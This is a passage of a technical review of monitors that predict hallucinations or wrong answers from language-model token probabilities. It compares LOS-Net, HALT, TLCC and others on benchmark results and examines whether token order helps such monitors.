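$$\text{RE}_t=p_t\,r_t\,w_1+p_t\,w_2.$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability, $r_t$ is its rank, rescaled to between −1 and 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned lists of numbers. LOS-Net joins this encoding to a compressed version of the 1,000 highest probabilities at that step. An extra position in its transformer gathers information from all the steps, and a final weighted sum turns that information into a score.

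Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets. In HotpotQA, the language models answered questions that require several facts, without supporting documents. In IMDB, they classified film reviews as positive or negative. In Movies, they named the actor who played a given role. The researchers trained each monitor on 10,000 labelled answers from the dataset it was tested on.

The table compares LOS-Net's AUROC with that of two baselines. "Best simple score" is the highest result among untrained scores, mainly the mean, minimum and maximum of the tokens' probabilities or logits (the raw values that a model converts into probabilities). "Text tokens only" is the better result from two trained networks that received the rank encoding but not the probabilities of the alternative tokens.

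| Language model | Dataset | Best simple score | Text tokens only | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | IMDB | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | IMDB | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | Movies | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
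| Qwen 2.5 7B | IMDB | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Movies | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

LOS-Net has the highest AUROC in all nine rows, but the size and source of its lead vary. On Movies with Llama, the average logit, which requires no training, scores within about two points of LOS-Net. On the same dataset with Qwen, including the probabilities of alternative tokens adds ten points.

On IMDB, almost all the improvement comes from training on labelled answers, and the alternatives add at most four points. IMDB also differs from the other tasks in allowing only two verdicts. If a model wrongly calls many reviews positive but rarely makes the opposite error, a monitor could score well by inferring the verdict from the probabilities. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test for this.

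Raising the number of probabilities per token from 10 to 1,000 increased the AUROC slightly or hardly at all, depending on the dataset, so LOS-Net should perform almost as well when a hosted service returns only the top 20. Training took between 4 and 18 minutes on one graphics processor for the Mistral and Llama monitors. Scoring an answer took 20 to 40 microseconds, while Mistral needed about two seconds to write one.

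### HALT's five derived features

HALT uses the top 20 log-probabilities, and Shapiro and colleagues add five features computed from them. The examples in the table assume that a model has just written "The capital of Australia is", giving "is" a probability of 0.99, and now writes "Canberra" from three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, these three stand in for the 20.

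| Feature | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Mean of all log-probabilities in the list | −1.34 |
| Rank proxy | Position of the text's token in the ranking, with 0 for the most likely | 0 |
| Top-K entropy | Entropy of the list after rescaling it to sum to one | 0.90 |
| Alternatives entropy | The same, after removing the text's token | 0.56 |
| Decision-entropy change | Two-way entropy at this token minus that at the previous token | +0.62 |

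The two-way entropy treats the step as a choice between the text's token, with rescaled probability $p$, and everything else:

$$H_{\text{bin}}(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is 0.67 for "Canberra" and 0.06 for "is". (The paper's prose describes the contest as one between the token and its strongest rival, but the formula groups all the rivals together.)

The other model in the earlier example spreads its remaining 0.4 probability evenly over forty tokens. HALT would receive nineteen of these as equally likely alternatives, and the alternatives entropy would be 2.94 instead of 0.56.

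For a fixed total probability, the average log-probability is highest when the tokens are equally likely. Twenty tokens with probability 0.05 each have an average of −3.0, while one token with 0.981 and nineteen with 0.001 each have an average of −6.6. The paper incorrectly describes the average as high when the model concentrates its probability. This error doesn't affect the monitor, which learns from the labels how to use the feature.

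The five features and 20 log-probabilities make 25 numbers per token. A small network expands them to 128. Five layers of bidirectional GRU then process the series, each with a memory of 256 numbers per direction, and HALT pools the memories into one probability of hallucination. Shapiro and colleagues trained two versions, HALT-L on probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and HALT-Q on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B.

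### The HUB benchmark

To test HALT on more than question answering, Shapiro and colleagues assembled HUB, the Hallucination detection Unified Benchmark. It regroups responses from four existing collections (FAVA, RAGTruth, HaluEval and CriticBench) into ten clusters by the ability they require, and adds no new labels.

HALT's training data consisted of about 60,000 responses from four clusters: chat, question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (turning structured records into prose). None came from the other six clusters, which cover algorithmic, commonsense, mathematical and symbolic reasoning, code generation and world knowledge.

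Those six weren't wholly unseen, though, because Shapiro and colleagues chose the model's settings and decision threshold on a validation set that included all ten clusters. To limit leakage, they drew validation and test answers from different source datasets. For mathematics, validation used word problems about tables, and the test used GSM8K, MATH and AQuA. They used the same threshold for every cluster.

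HALT's main competitor on HUB is Lettuce, a text classifier with 150 million parameters that marks the spans of a response it predicts are hallucinated. Lettuce was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers based on source documents. The table gives macro-F1 for both HALT versions, Lettuce, and the alternatives entropy averaged over the response. It also has a column for flagging every response, with scores that follow from each cluster's share of wrong answers. The first four rows are the clusters HALT was trained on.

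| Cluster | Test answers | Wrong | Flag everything | Average alternatives entropy | Lettuce | HALT-L | HALT-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,278 | 52% | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Data-to-text | 900 | 64% | 0.391 | 0.392 | 0.834 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Question answering | 1,400 | 29% | 0.227 | 0.434 | 0.773 | 0.741 | 0.688 |
| Summarisation | 1,400 | 32% | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.708 |
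| Algorithmic | 250 | 32% | 0.242 | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.768 | 0.327 |
| Code generation | 300 | 62% | 0.381 | 0.667 | 0.381 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
| Commonsense | 900 | 47% | 0.320 | 0.343 | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.413 |
| Mathematical | 1,004 | 72% | 0.420 | 0.616 | 0.418 | 0.727 | 0.629 |
| Symbolic | 500 | 33% | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.334 | 0.654 | 0.498 |
| World knowledge | 182 | 80% | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.769 | 0.585 |

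Over all 8,114 answers, HALT-L (the Llama version) scores 0.670, Lettuce 0.640 and HALT-Q (the Qwen version) 0.627. If each cluster counts equally, the scores are 0.630, 0.485 and 0.556. HALT-L's lead over Lettuce then grows from 3 points to 14.5, because 182 world-knowledge answers carry as much weight as 1,400 answers to questions. With this many answers, the 3-point lead is probably more than sampling noise, but HALT-Q scores slightly below Lettuce on the same pooled set.

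Most of the larger gap comes from algorithmic reasoning, code and world knowledge, where Lettuce's scores are the same, to three decimals, as those for flagging everything. Lettuce learned to find text that departs from a source document, and object-counting puzzles have no such document. HALT-L's 0.768 there is impressive for a monitor trained on no reasoning tasks, but outscoring Lettuce is little further evidence of its ability. HALT-L also outscored a text classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on HALT's own training responses, which is a fairer comparison.

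### Where HALT loses, and how firm its wins are

HALT fails worst on code generation. HALT-L scores 0.477, while the average alternatives entropy, a single number with one threshold, scores 0.667. None of the four training clusters is about code or mathematics, yet HALT-L does well on mathematics.

An even simpler score does better than HALT on code. Shapiro and colleagues included the average decision-entropy change among their baselines, and it scored 0.620 on code and 0.670 on mathematics. As they define the feature, averaging it cancels every intermediate step:

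$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(H_t-H_{t-1}\big)=\frac{H_T-H_1}{T},$$

where $H_t$ is the two-way entropy at token $t$. The score depends only on the first token, the last token and the length of the response. On mathematics it beat HALT-Q (0.629) and came within six points of HALT-L.

HALT also scores below Lettuce on data-to-text and question answering, two of the three clusters that draw on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth's own test set, Lettuce reaches an AUROC of 0.826 and a macro-F1 of 0.800, against 0.707 and 0.657 for HALT-L. Checking a text against its source depends on the words, and HALT receives only probabilities. Lettuce was also trained only on RAGTruth. On FAVA's annotated responses, HALT-L has the best macro-F1 among the methods with a reported figure, at 0.616. Its AUROC of 0.613 is below the 0.682 of LLM-Check, a method that analyses the language model's attention.

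The paper counts seven clusters as wins for HALT-L, which is right if HALT-Q is left out of the comparison, since HALT-Q does better on summarisation. Some of the wins are based on few answers. World knowledge has only 36 correct answers in its test set and 12 in validation, and the share of wrong answers drops from 95% to 80% between the two. The algorithmic test cluster has 250 answers, all from one object-counting dataset. Shapiro and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of ±5 to 12 points for the smallest held-out clusters and ±4 to 7 for larger ones.

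The difference between the two HALT versions, however, is too large to be sampling error. On the algorithmic cluster, HALT-L scores 0.768 and HALT-Q 0.327, although both have the same design and were trained on the same responses. They differ only in some training settings and in the language model that supplied the probabilities. Success on a new kind of reasoning task thus depends heavily on the scoring model, which could not have been seen from HALT-L's results alone. Shapiro and colleagues trained six more monitors, for models of 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and the monitors' overall scores ranged from 0.593 to 0.659.

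### What a single threshold does to the simple scores

The simple scores appear to perform very poorly on HUB, in large part because of their thresholds. In five of the ten clusters, perplexity's macro-F1 is within 0.001 of the result from flagging every response. Typical perplexity differs between tasks such as short puzzles and long biographies, so a single threshold for all tasks can flag nearly every response in a cluster or almost none.

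On RAGTruth, two other simple scores resemble perplexity in combining a tolerable AUROC with a low macro-F1.

| Score on RAGTruth | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.630 | 0.260 |
| Average alternatives entropy | 0.663 | 0.372 |
| Average decision-entropy change | 0.657 | 0.473 |
| HALT-L | 0.707 | 0.657 |

HALT-L leads the average alternatives entropy by 28 points in macro-F1 but only 4 in AUROC. Much of its advantage on this dataset therefore comes from having scores on a scale that suits the shared threshold, and a smaller part comes from ranking the answers better. That scale is useful because anyone who deploys a monitor must choose a threshold, but setting a separate threshold for each task might give a simple score much of the same benefit.

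HALT-L has an AUROC of 0.72 on the full HUB benchmark. The paper does not report a full-benchmark AUROC for the simple scores, so the gap in ranking ability between them and HALT-L is unknown.

### HALT on answers the model wrote itself

All the HUB results use teacher forcing, usually on text by other writers. In a smaller set of tests, Shapiro and colleagues applied HALT-L to answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself. They used three datasets that HALT-L had not trained on: CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), SQuAD (single questions about a passage) and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles). The table gives the AUROCs; TOHA is a method that analyses the model's attention patterns.

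| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 extra samples | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| TOHA | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| HALT-L | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

HALT-L has the highest score on SQuAD, 25 points above SelfCheckGPT, but scores 26 points below SelfCheckGPT on CoQA. Both datasets consist of questions about a passage, so it's hard to predict how the two methods would compare on a new task of that kind. Shapiro and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from a 2026 paper by Bazarova and colleagues, which makes small differences unreliable but hardly affects differences this large.

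HALT-L reached 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.66 on Movies, again without training on either. The paper lists LOS-Net at 0.69 and 0.77 after training on each dataset with the top 50 log-probabilities. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, the preceding version of the model, the best simple scores that involved no training were higher than HALT-L's, at 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on Movies. This comparison is rough because the model versions differ and the labels may too, but it provides no evidence that HALT's large lead over simple scores on HUB carries over to short answers that a model writes itself.

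### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and much of that text explores ideas the model later drops. For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on answers to 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on about 52,000 questions from six others, which covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. String matching decided whether multiple-choice answers were correct, and GPT-5 nano judged the rest.

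Storing a full distribution for every token of every trace would have taken too much space. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore split each trace into chunks, starting a new one at phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Their probability-based estimator, TLCC, receives a few statistics about the token distributions in each chunk. The version in the main results, TLCC-Conv, slides a learned filter along the series of chunks, so each output combines several neighbouring chunks. It can use the order of the chunks, but it can detect fine patterns within a chunk only if the statistics capture them.

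The table compares it with estimators that use other inputs. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar estimated probabilities, between the probability an estimator assigns to an answer being right and the actual share of right answers. A lower error is better.

| Estimator | Input | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate in words | 0.603 | 0.279 |
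| PHSV | Hidden states, judged one chunk at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| TLCC-Conv | Probability statistics of all chunks | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| SFHS-Conv | Hidden states of all chunks | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GraphSAGE | Hidden states, linked as a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Ettin | Full text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Ettin with chunk structure | Full text, divided into chunks | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two convolutional estimators. TLCC-Conv, which replaces SFHS-Conv's hidden states with a few probability statistics, scores only 1.4 AUROC points lower. Ettin, a text encoder, scores 3.3 points higher than TLCC-Conv. This gap is modest, because the AUROC of each of these three estimators had a standard deviation of about 4 points across the six language models.

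Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that an estimator needs the meaning of the text as well as uncertainty signals to best separate correct from incorrect output. Their results support this for chunk-level statistics. They did not test a monitor that uses the full token series, which might do better or worse.

Ettin's lead also depends on the measure. At the paper's decision threshold, it caught 29% of the wrong answers and TLCC-Conv caught 42%.

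All these AUROCs are low, partly because of the test's design. No test dataset appeared in training, whereas LOS-Net was trained and tested on the same datasets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also chose each estimator's settings by a mixture of AUROC and calibration, which may have reduced the estimators' ranking ability. They discarded about 6.5% of the generated traces, mainly empty outputs and repetition loops. Repetition loops can have low entropy, which makes them hard to detect as failures, so removing them may have made the task easier for TLCC.

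### Runs by agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the log-probabilities of the tokens at every step to estimate whether a whole run will succeed. They reduce each run to 48 features, which measure changes in confidence from step to step, fluctuations within a step, the state of the first and last steps, and the run's length and structure. A logistic regression then combines the features into a score. Like WEPR, it uses a weighted sum, but several of its features depend on order.

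With a penalty that drops unhelpful features, the method reached AUROCs of 0.752 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, 0.706 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and 0.644 on Humanity's Last Exam. The best untrained baselines reached 0.699, 0.649 and 0.628, respectively. Calibration improved far more on the hardest test, Humanity's Last Exam, where the calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.433 for the best baseline. An estimator that gave every run the average success rate would also have almost no calibration error, so the AUROC of 0.644 better measures how well the method identifies failed runs.

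Zhang and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a transformer on the raw log-probabilities. When trained on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, both had higher average error than the 48-feature regression, and their results fluctuated much more. By contrast, HALT had about 60,000 labelled responses, and LOS-Net had 10,000 per dataset. When each labelled example requires a complete agent run, hand-chosen features may still be the better option, even if the order of the log-probabilities carries useful information.

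## Shuffling and ablation experiments on token order

The benchmark tests compared different monitors, but none compared the same monitor with and without token order. A shuffling experiment makes this comparison by putting the rows of each trajectory in random order, retraining the monitor and measuring how far its score falls. Without retraining, a monitor might do badly on shuffled rows just because they look unfamiliar, even if order carried no useful information.

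### What HALT's comparison varies

Shapiro and colleagues compared nine models on HUB, their hallucination benchmark. Two, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), received only summary statistics for each response. The other seven received measurements for every token, in order. The table gives macro-F1 on the pooled test set.

| Model | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
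| XGBoost | Summaries | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | Summaries | 0.430 |
| Plain bidirectional RNN | Every token | 0.551 |
| Convolutional network | Every token | 0.565 |
| One-way GRU | Every token | 0.600 |
| LOS-Net design | Every token | 0.613 |
| Transformer | Every token | 0.618 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Every token | 0.655 |
| Bidirectional GRU (HALT-L) | Every token | 0.670 |

The paper attributes the gap of 12 to 24 points between the seven sequence models and the summaries to temporal structure. But the sequence models also receive separate measurements for each token, which the summaries lack, and these could help even if token order doesn't.

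Suppose a model writes two tokens. At one step it gives one candidate a probability of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each, for an entropy of 1.84. At the other step it gives three candidates 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.86. One answer contains a 0.05 token from the high-entropy step and the 0.5 token from the low-entropy step, while a second answer contains the 0.5 token from the high-entropy step and the 0.05 token from the low-entropy step. The mean, minimum and maximum of both log-probability and entropy are the same for the two answers, but only the second contains a token to which the model gave far less probability than two other candidates. A monitor that receives each token's log-probability and entropy together can distinguish the two answers regardless of token order.

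An order-free network could use such information by passing every row through the same small network and averaging the results. Comparing HALT with that network, or training HALT on shuffled rows, would show how much token order contributes. Shapiro and colleagues report neither experiment in the main text or appendices. They did test how much the alternatives at each token contribute. When they cut the list from 20 log-probabilities to one but kept the tokens in order, HALT-L's macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.593. They also ruled out response length as the main explanation for HALT-L's performance, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT-L.

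The two summary models are also weak baselines. Both score below the 0.507 that random verdicts in the right proportions would get, which suggests that their thresholds are badly placed. The average alternatives entropy, a single number that requires no training, scores 0.429, almost the same as the logistic regression. The average decision-entropy change, which depends only on the first token, the last token and the length, scores 0.480.

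Differences among the seven sequence models also don't measure the effect of token order, because all seven receive the tokens in order. HALT-L's seven-point lead over the one-way GRU fits the developers' view that errors often become recognisable in retrospect. But the lead could also have other causes, because a second pass usually adds weights to the network and lets each memory draw on the whole response.

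### LOS-Net's two reduced versions

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained two networks without the alternatives' probabilities. One is a transformer with position codes, and the other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with neither recurrence nor attention. The transformer had the higher AUROC in five of the nine hallucination tests and the MLP in four. The transformer's AUROC was 0.4 points higher on average, ranging from 3.2 points lower to 3.0 points higher on individual tests.

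The meaning of this near-tie depends on how the MLP receives its input, which the paper's definition of the MLP does not specify. If the MLP takes the whole answer as one long list, it has separate weights for each position and can also use order. If it processes tokens one at a time and averages the results, the tie suggests that order adds little on these tasks.

On BookMIA, a test of whether a book was in a model's training data, the transformer scored higher in all four comparisons, by 4 to 23 points. Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of token order, because a transformer can also compare tokens with one another, which it could do without position codes.

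### A GRU trained on shuffled tokens

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reports a shuffling experiment with retraining for a monitor that scores each token (here, each word) rather than the whole response. The data come from RAGTruth, where annotators marked the hallucinated passages in responses by six language models. About 5.6% of the tokens fall inside a marked passage.

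Each token has 33 features. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word also occurs in the source document. Seven come from a model that predicts whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The last six come from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that scores the text by teacher forcing.

Itkin trained four models on these features. The shuffled version changed the order of the tokens in both training and testing but kept each token's features with its label. AUROC here compares tokens instead of responses, and each figure is an average over ten training runs.

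| Model | What it can use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of one token's features | 0.730 |
| MLP | Any combination of one token's features | 0.765 |
| Bidirectional GRU, shuffled | Features of all tokens, in random order | 0.791 |
| Bidirectional GRU | Features of all tokens, in true order | 0.840 |

True token order accounts for 4.9 points, or 44%, of the GRU's lead over logistic regression. The MLP has almost as many weights as the GRU (112,000 against 121,000), so network size doesn't explain why the GRU outperforms it.

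The other 6.1 points came from steps that did not need the true token order. In HALT's comparison, a large part of the gap between summaries and sequence models may also remain after shuffling.

Two one-way GRUs beat the shuffled GRU even though each could use only the tokens on one side of the word it was scoring, which supports the finding that order helps. The one that read forwards reached 0.802 and the one that read backwards reached 0.817. Itkin suggests that the backward version did better because several features already summarise earlier tokens, so a forward pass partly repeats them.

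Most of the benefit comes from nearby tokens. A convolutional network with filters at most seven tokens wide reached 0.813, three quarters of the way from logistic regression's score to the full GRU's.

### Errors that come in runs

Itkin explains the value of token order by modelling the labels as a Markov chain, in which each label's probability depends only on the previous label. The probability that a token is hallucinated is 0.006 after a correct token and 0.902 after a hallucinated one. Runs of hallucinated tokens in this model therefore average about ten tokens, or 1/(1 − 0.902). The marked passages have a mean length of 9.4 tokens and a median of 5.

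The same probabilities show how much one label reveals about the next. With no context, the uncertainty about a token's label is 0.318 bits. Once the previous label is known, the average uncertainty falls to

$$h=0.942\,H(0.006)+0.058\,H(0.098)\approx 0.077\ \text{bits},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, and 0.942 and 0.058 are the long-run shares of correct and hallucinated tokens in the chain. The previous label thus removes 76% of the uncertainty, and the labels on both sides together remove 91%. The effect fades with distance. The correlation between two labels shrinks by a factor of 0.896 for each token between them, which leaves a third of it at a distance of ten.

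These percentages describe the annotators' labels, which a monitor does not receive. They can't be used to predict the gain in AUROC, but they show how order can help, because evidence about one token is also evidence about its neighbours. TinyLlama's average entropy rose from 1.18 just before a marked passage to 1.66 at its first token. A GRU can carry this signal forward to later tokens that look unremarkable on their own. In Itkin's data, the GRU's estimated probability of hallucination rose from 0.45 just before a passage to 0.65 at the twentieth token.

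HALT, LOS-Net and ShED-HD give one verdict per response, so they don't have to infer labels for neighbouring tokens. If one token strongly suggests an error, the response is suspect regardless of the surrounding tokens. Order might still help these monitors, for instance by distinguishing a cluster of unlikely tokens from the same number scattered through the text. But the 4.9-point benefit comes largely from locating errors, so it isn't an estimate of how much order helps in judging a whole response.

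### Probabilities and leftover order in Itkin's features

Most of Itkin's result does not depend on token probabilities. In a single training run, the GRU scored 0.832 with only the twenty text features and 0.845 with all 33 features. Logistic regression on the text features scored 0.702, so the GRU leads by 13 points even without token probabilities. TinyLlama's log-probability and entropy, each used alone, had AUROCs of about 0.55.

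TinyLlama's entropy partly reflects style. Itkin found that entropy was 0.295 higher in hallucinated text than in correct text when the two came from different language models, but only 0.090 higher when they came from the same model.

The shuffling also left some information about order in place. Twelve features summarise a token's surroundings, including running averages, averages over the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and changes from one token to the next. Itkin computed them before shuffling, so each token kept a small summary of its original surroundings. Other features record the token's position in the response and in its sentence. The shuffled GRU could in principle use these positions to infer that tokens 41 and 42 were adjacent, although this would be hard for a recurrent network when the two are far apart in the shuffled list.

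Even logistic regression therefore had some information about order. If Itkin had removed that information, the shuffled GRU would probably have scored lower, making the measured value of order larger. So 4.9 points may underestimate the value of order for this task, though it is weak evidence about monitors that use only probabilities.

### A signal that compares neighbouring steps

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested order with token probabilities alone and with one verdict per response. They did not train a monitor. Their signal adds the entropy at each step to a measure of how much the next-token distribution has changed since the step before:

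$$I_t=D_t+H_t,\qquad D_t=\tfrac12\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{m_t(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v p_{t-1}(v)\log\frac{p_{t-1}(v)}{m_t(v)}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the average of the two distributions. The change $D_t$, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and has a maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they share no tokens. The earlier choice between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne had an entropy of 0.90. If none of the three cities was a candidate at the previous step, $D_t$ is 0.69 and the signal is 1.59.

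The score for a whole response is the signal's highest value, so shuffling the signal values does not change it. Shuffling the distributions before computing the signal can change the score, because each $D_t$ then compares two steps that were not neighbours in the text.

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of shuffling on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which Llama 3.2 1B answered by always choosing its most likely token. They also computed the peak over only the first 50 tokens. The table shows the AUROC for predicting a wrong answer.

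| Condition | Peak over the whole response | Peak over the first 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Shuffled distributions | 0.652 | 0.641 |
| Shuffled signal values | 0.657 | 0.617 |

Scrambling the neighbours lowers the score for the whole response by half a point, so the comparison between steps evidently contributes very little. Further results confirm this. The highest entropy alone, which does not depend on order, has an AUROC of 0.650. The largest change in entropy between neighbouring steps has an AUROC of 0.563, and the largest $D_t$ has 0.511, close to guessing.

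A likely reason is that $D_t$ is nearly always close to its maximum, because in ordinary text the candidates for one word are rarely the candidates for the next. At the signal's peak, of all the tokens in the top-ten lists for that step and the one before, only 16% to 18% appeared in both lists. Chen and colleagues suggest that cutting the distributions to the top 50 tokens makes the problem worse.

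The results for the first 50 tokens seem to show a greater effect of order, with drops of 2.3 and 4.7 points, but shuffling also changes which tokens fall inside that window. After shuffling, the peak comes from a random selection of the response's tokens instead of its opening. The drops therefore suggest that the opening was more informative than a random sample, an effect of position that doesn't require any relation between neighbouring tokens.

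It is also uncertain how far the drop would generalise. The model answered only 12% of the problems correctly, so each AUROC depends on about 37 correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the original 0.664 runs from 0.545 to 0.769. The shuffled and original scores use the same responses, so the differences between them are more precise than that interval suggests, but the paper gives no interval for the differences. On the full GSM8K test set, the peak over the first 50 tokens was a worse predictor than the peak over the whole response for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.565 to 0.654 compared with 0.643 to 0.714.

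### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues also asked whether it matters when the peak occurs. They took 100 responses from Llama 3.2 1B to GSM8K problems, this time with the full vocabulary, and grouped them by the peak's position. They then repeated the analysis with the highest peak in the first 50 tokens.

| Position of the peak | Share, whole response | Accuracy | Share, first 50 tokens | Accuracy |
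|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57% | 46% | 13% | 54% |
| Second quarter | 29% | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Second half | 14% | 14% | 53% | 28% |

They describe early peaks as corrective and late ones as destructive, on the theory that a model needs a certain number of tokens to return to sound reasoning. A peak at token 40 can still have many tokens after it, so the fixed window answers the objection that a late peak leaves no time to recover.

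Only 14 responses had a late peak by the first definition, and two were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 2% to 43%. When Chen and colleagues moved the cut-offs, the accuracy gap between early-peak and late-peak responses stayed between 23 and 41 percentage points, but the late-peak group never had more than 19 responses.

A response whose signal peaks early may be correct because the model was never very uncertain about the mathematics, rather than because it recovered. Models are often unsure how to phrase their opening words, which Moslonka and colleagues found could cause false alarms in their order-free monitor. If the highest peak falls there, the signal was lower at every later step, including the calculation. Comparing early and late peaks of equal strength would help to separate the two explanations. The paper does this for example responses, but its accuracy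 figures combine peaks of all strengths.

Timing could help a monitor because the same high entropy might deserve less weight in an opening phrase than in the middle of a sum, and a network that receives the tokens in order can learn that difference. But a simple rule for early and late peaks may not carry over to other tasks, since even the link between peak strength and error can reverse. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the peak had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning that correct answers nearly always had stronger peaks than incorrect ones, though only eight of the 300 answers were correct.

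### HALT's pooling and features

Researchers also examine the components of a trained monitor for signs that it uses token order. Shapiro and colleagues replaced HALT's pooling step, which averages the 15% of memories with the largest magnitude. Macro-F1 on validation data fell by 1.8 points when they averaged all the memories, 2.4 points when they took the largest value of each entry, and 0.6 points when they used a learned attention layer.

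The HALT paper concludes that the evidence for a hallucination is concentrated in a few places. The support for this is modest, because averaging the top 50% of memories scored within 0.8 points of averaging the top 15%. Concentrated evidence also doesn't imply that order matters. The minimum log-probability, for example, depends on a single token but stays the same when the log-probabilities are reordered. HALT's pooling step ignores the order of the memories, so order can affect the verdict only through the GRU.

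In another test, they started with the 20 log-probabilities and added HALT's five derived features one at a time.

| Input to HALT-L | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 20 log-probabilities | 0.616 |
| + average log-probability | 0.618 |
| + alternatives entropy | 0.647 |
| + rank proxy | 0.657 |
| + top-K entropy | 0.660 |
| + decision-entropy change | 0.670 |
| Five features, no log-probabilities | 0.638 |

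The decision-entropy change is the only feature that compares a token with its predecessor, and it adds one point. Changes between neighbouring tokens may still matter more than this gain suggests, because a GRU can calculate them from the log-probabilities it already has, and the feature may only reduce what it has to learn. The gain also depends on which features were added first. Every monitor in the table received its tokens in order, so the test cannot show the effect of removing that order.

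### Why attributions and attention weights are weak evidence

An attribution method scores how much each input contributes to a network's output. Shapiro and colleagues used gradient × input, which multiplies an input's value by the rate at which the output changes with it. They averaged the size of this product for each of HALT's 25 inputs. The alternatives entropy ranked first at 0.042, followed by the log-probability of the fifteenth alternative at 0.039. The log-probability of the token in the text ranked ninth and the decision-entropy change tenth, at 0.026.

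These averages contain no information about order, since they give one number per feature rather than one per position. They also do not reliably show which features matter. The log-probabilities of the fifteenth and seventeenth alternatives, both near the top of the list, tend to rise and fall together, and a network can weight such inputs in many ways. Suppose two inputs are always equal and a monitor needs their common value. It could use the first alone, half of each, or three times the first minus twice the second. All three versions give the same output on every answer, but when the value is 2, the attributions are 2 and 0 in the first version, 1 and 1 in the second, and 6 and −4 in the third.

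Multiplying the gradient by the input's value adds another distortion. If the fifteenth alternative has a log-probability of −9 and the token in the text has −0.5, equal gradients would give the alternative eighteen times the attribution.

ShED-HD gives each position an attention weight, and Vathul and colleagues found high weights for early tokens. But each weight applies to an LSTM memory that combines information from the whole answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of that position's token alone.

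The simplified GRU from the ten-token example shows the problem. In Answer C, the ninth token is very unlikely and the other nine each have a probability of 0.95. When the network reads backwards, its memory at the eighth token is 0.76, almost all of it left over from the ninth. Without the unlikely token, the memory there would be below 0.02. A monitor with all its attention weight on the eighth token would therefore be responding to the ninth. By the first token the memory has decayed to 0.20, still several times its value for a uniformly confident answer.

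A memory with a large weight may also have little effect on the verdict if the layers after the attention step hardly respond to its contents.

Differences in answer length can also create an apparent preference for early tokens, because the attention weights in each answer add up to one. Suppose half the answers have 10 tokens, half have 40, and the monitor spreads its attention evenly over each answer. Every token then gets a weight of 0.1 in the short answers and 0.025 in the long ones. Averaged over all answers, the first ten positions get 0.0625 each and the next thirty get 0.0125, a fivefold difference even though the monitor has no preference. A better test of whether early tokens matter more would be to retrain ShED-HD twice, once without the first few entropies and once without the same number from later in the answer.

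## Token probabilities at forks, first errors and points of commitment

Token order can help a monitor only if errors leave a recognisable pattern across successive tokens. For example, entropy might jump where the answer goes wrong, then fall as the model continues from its mistake. To check for this pattern, researchers need to know which tokens change the answer, and they can't determine that from token probabilities alone.

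### Resampling an answer at every token

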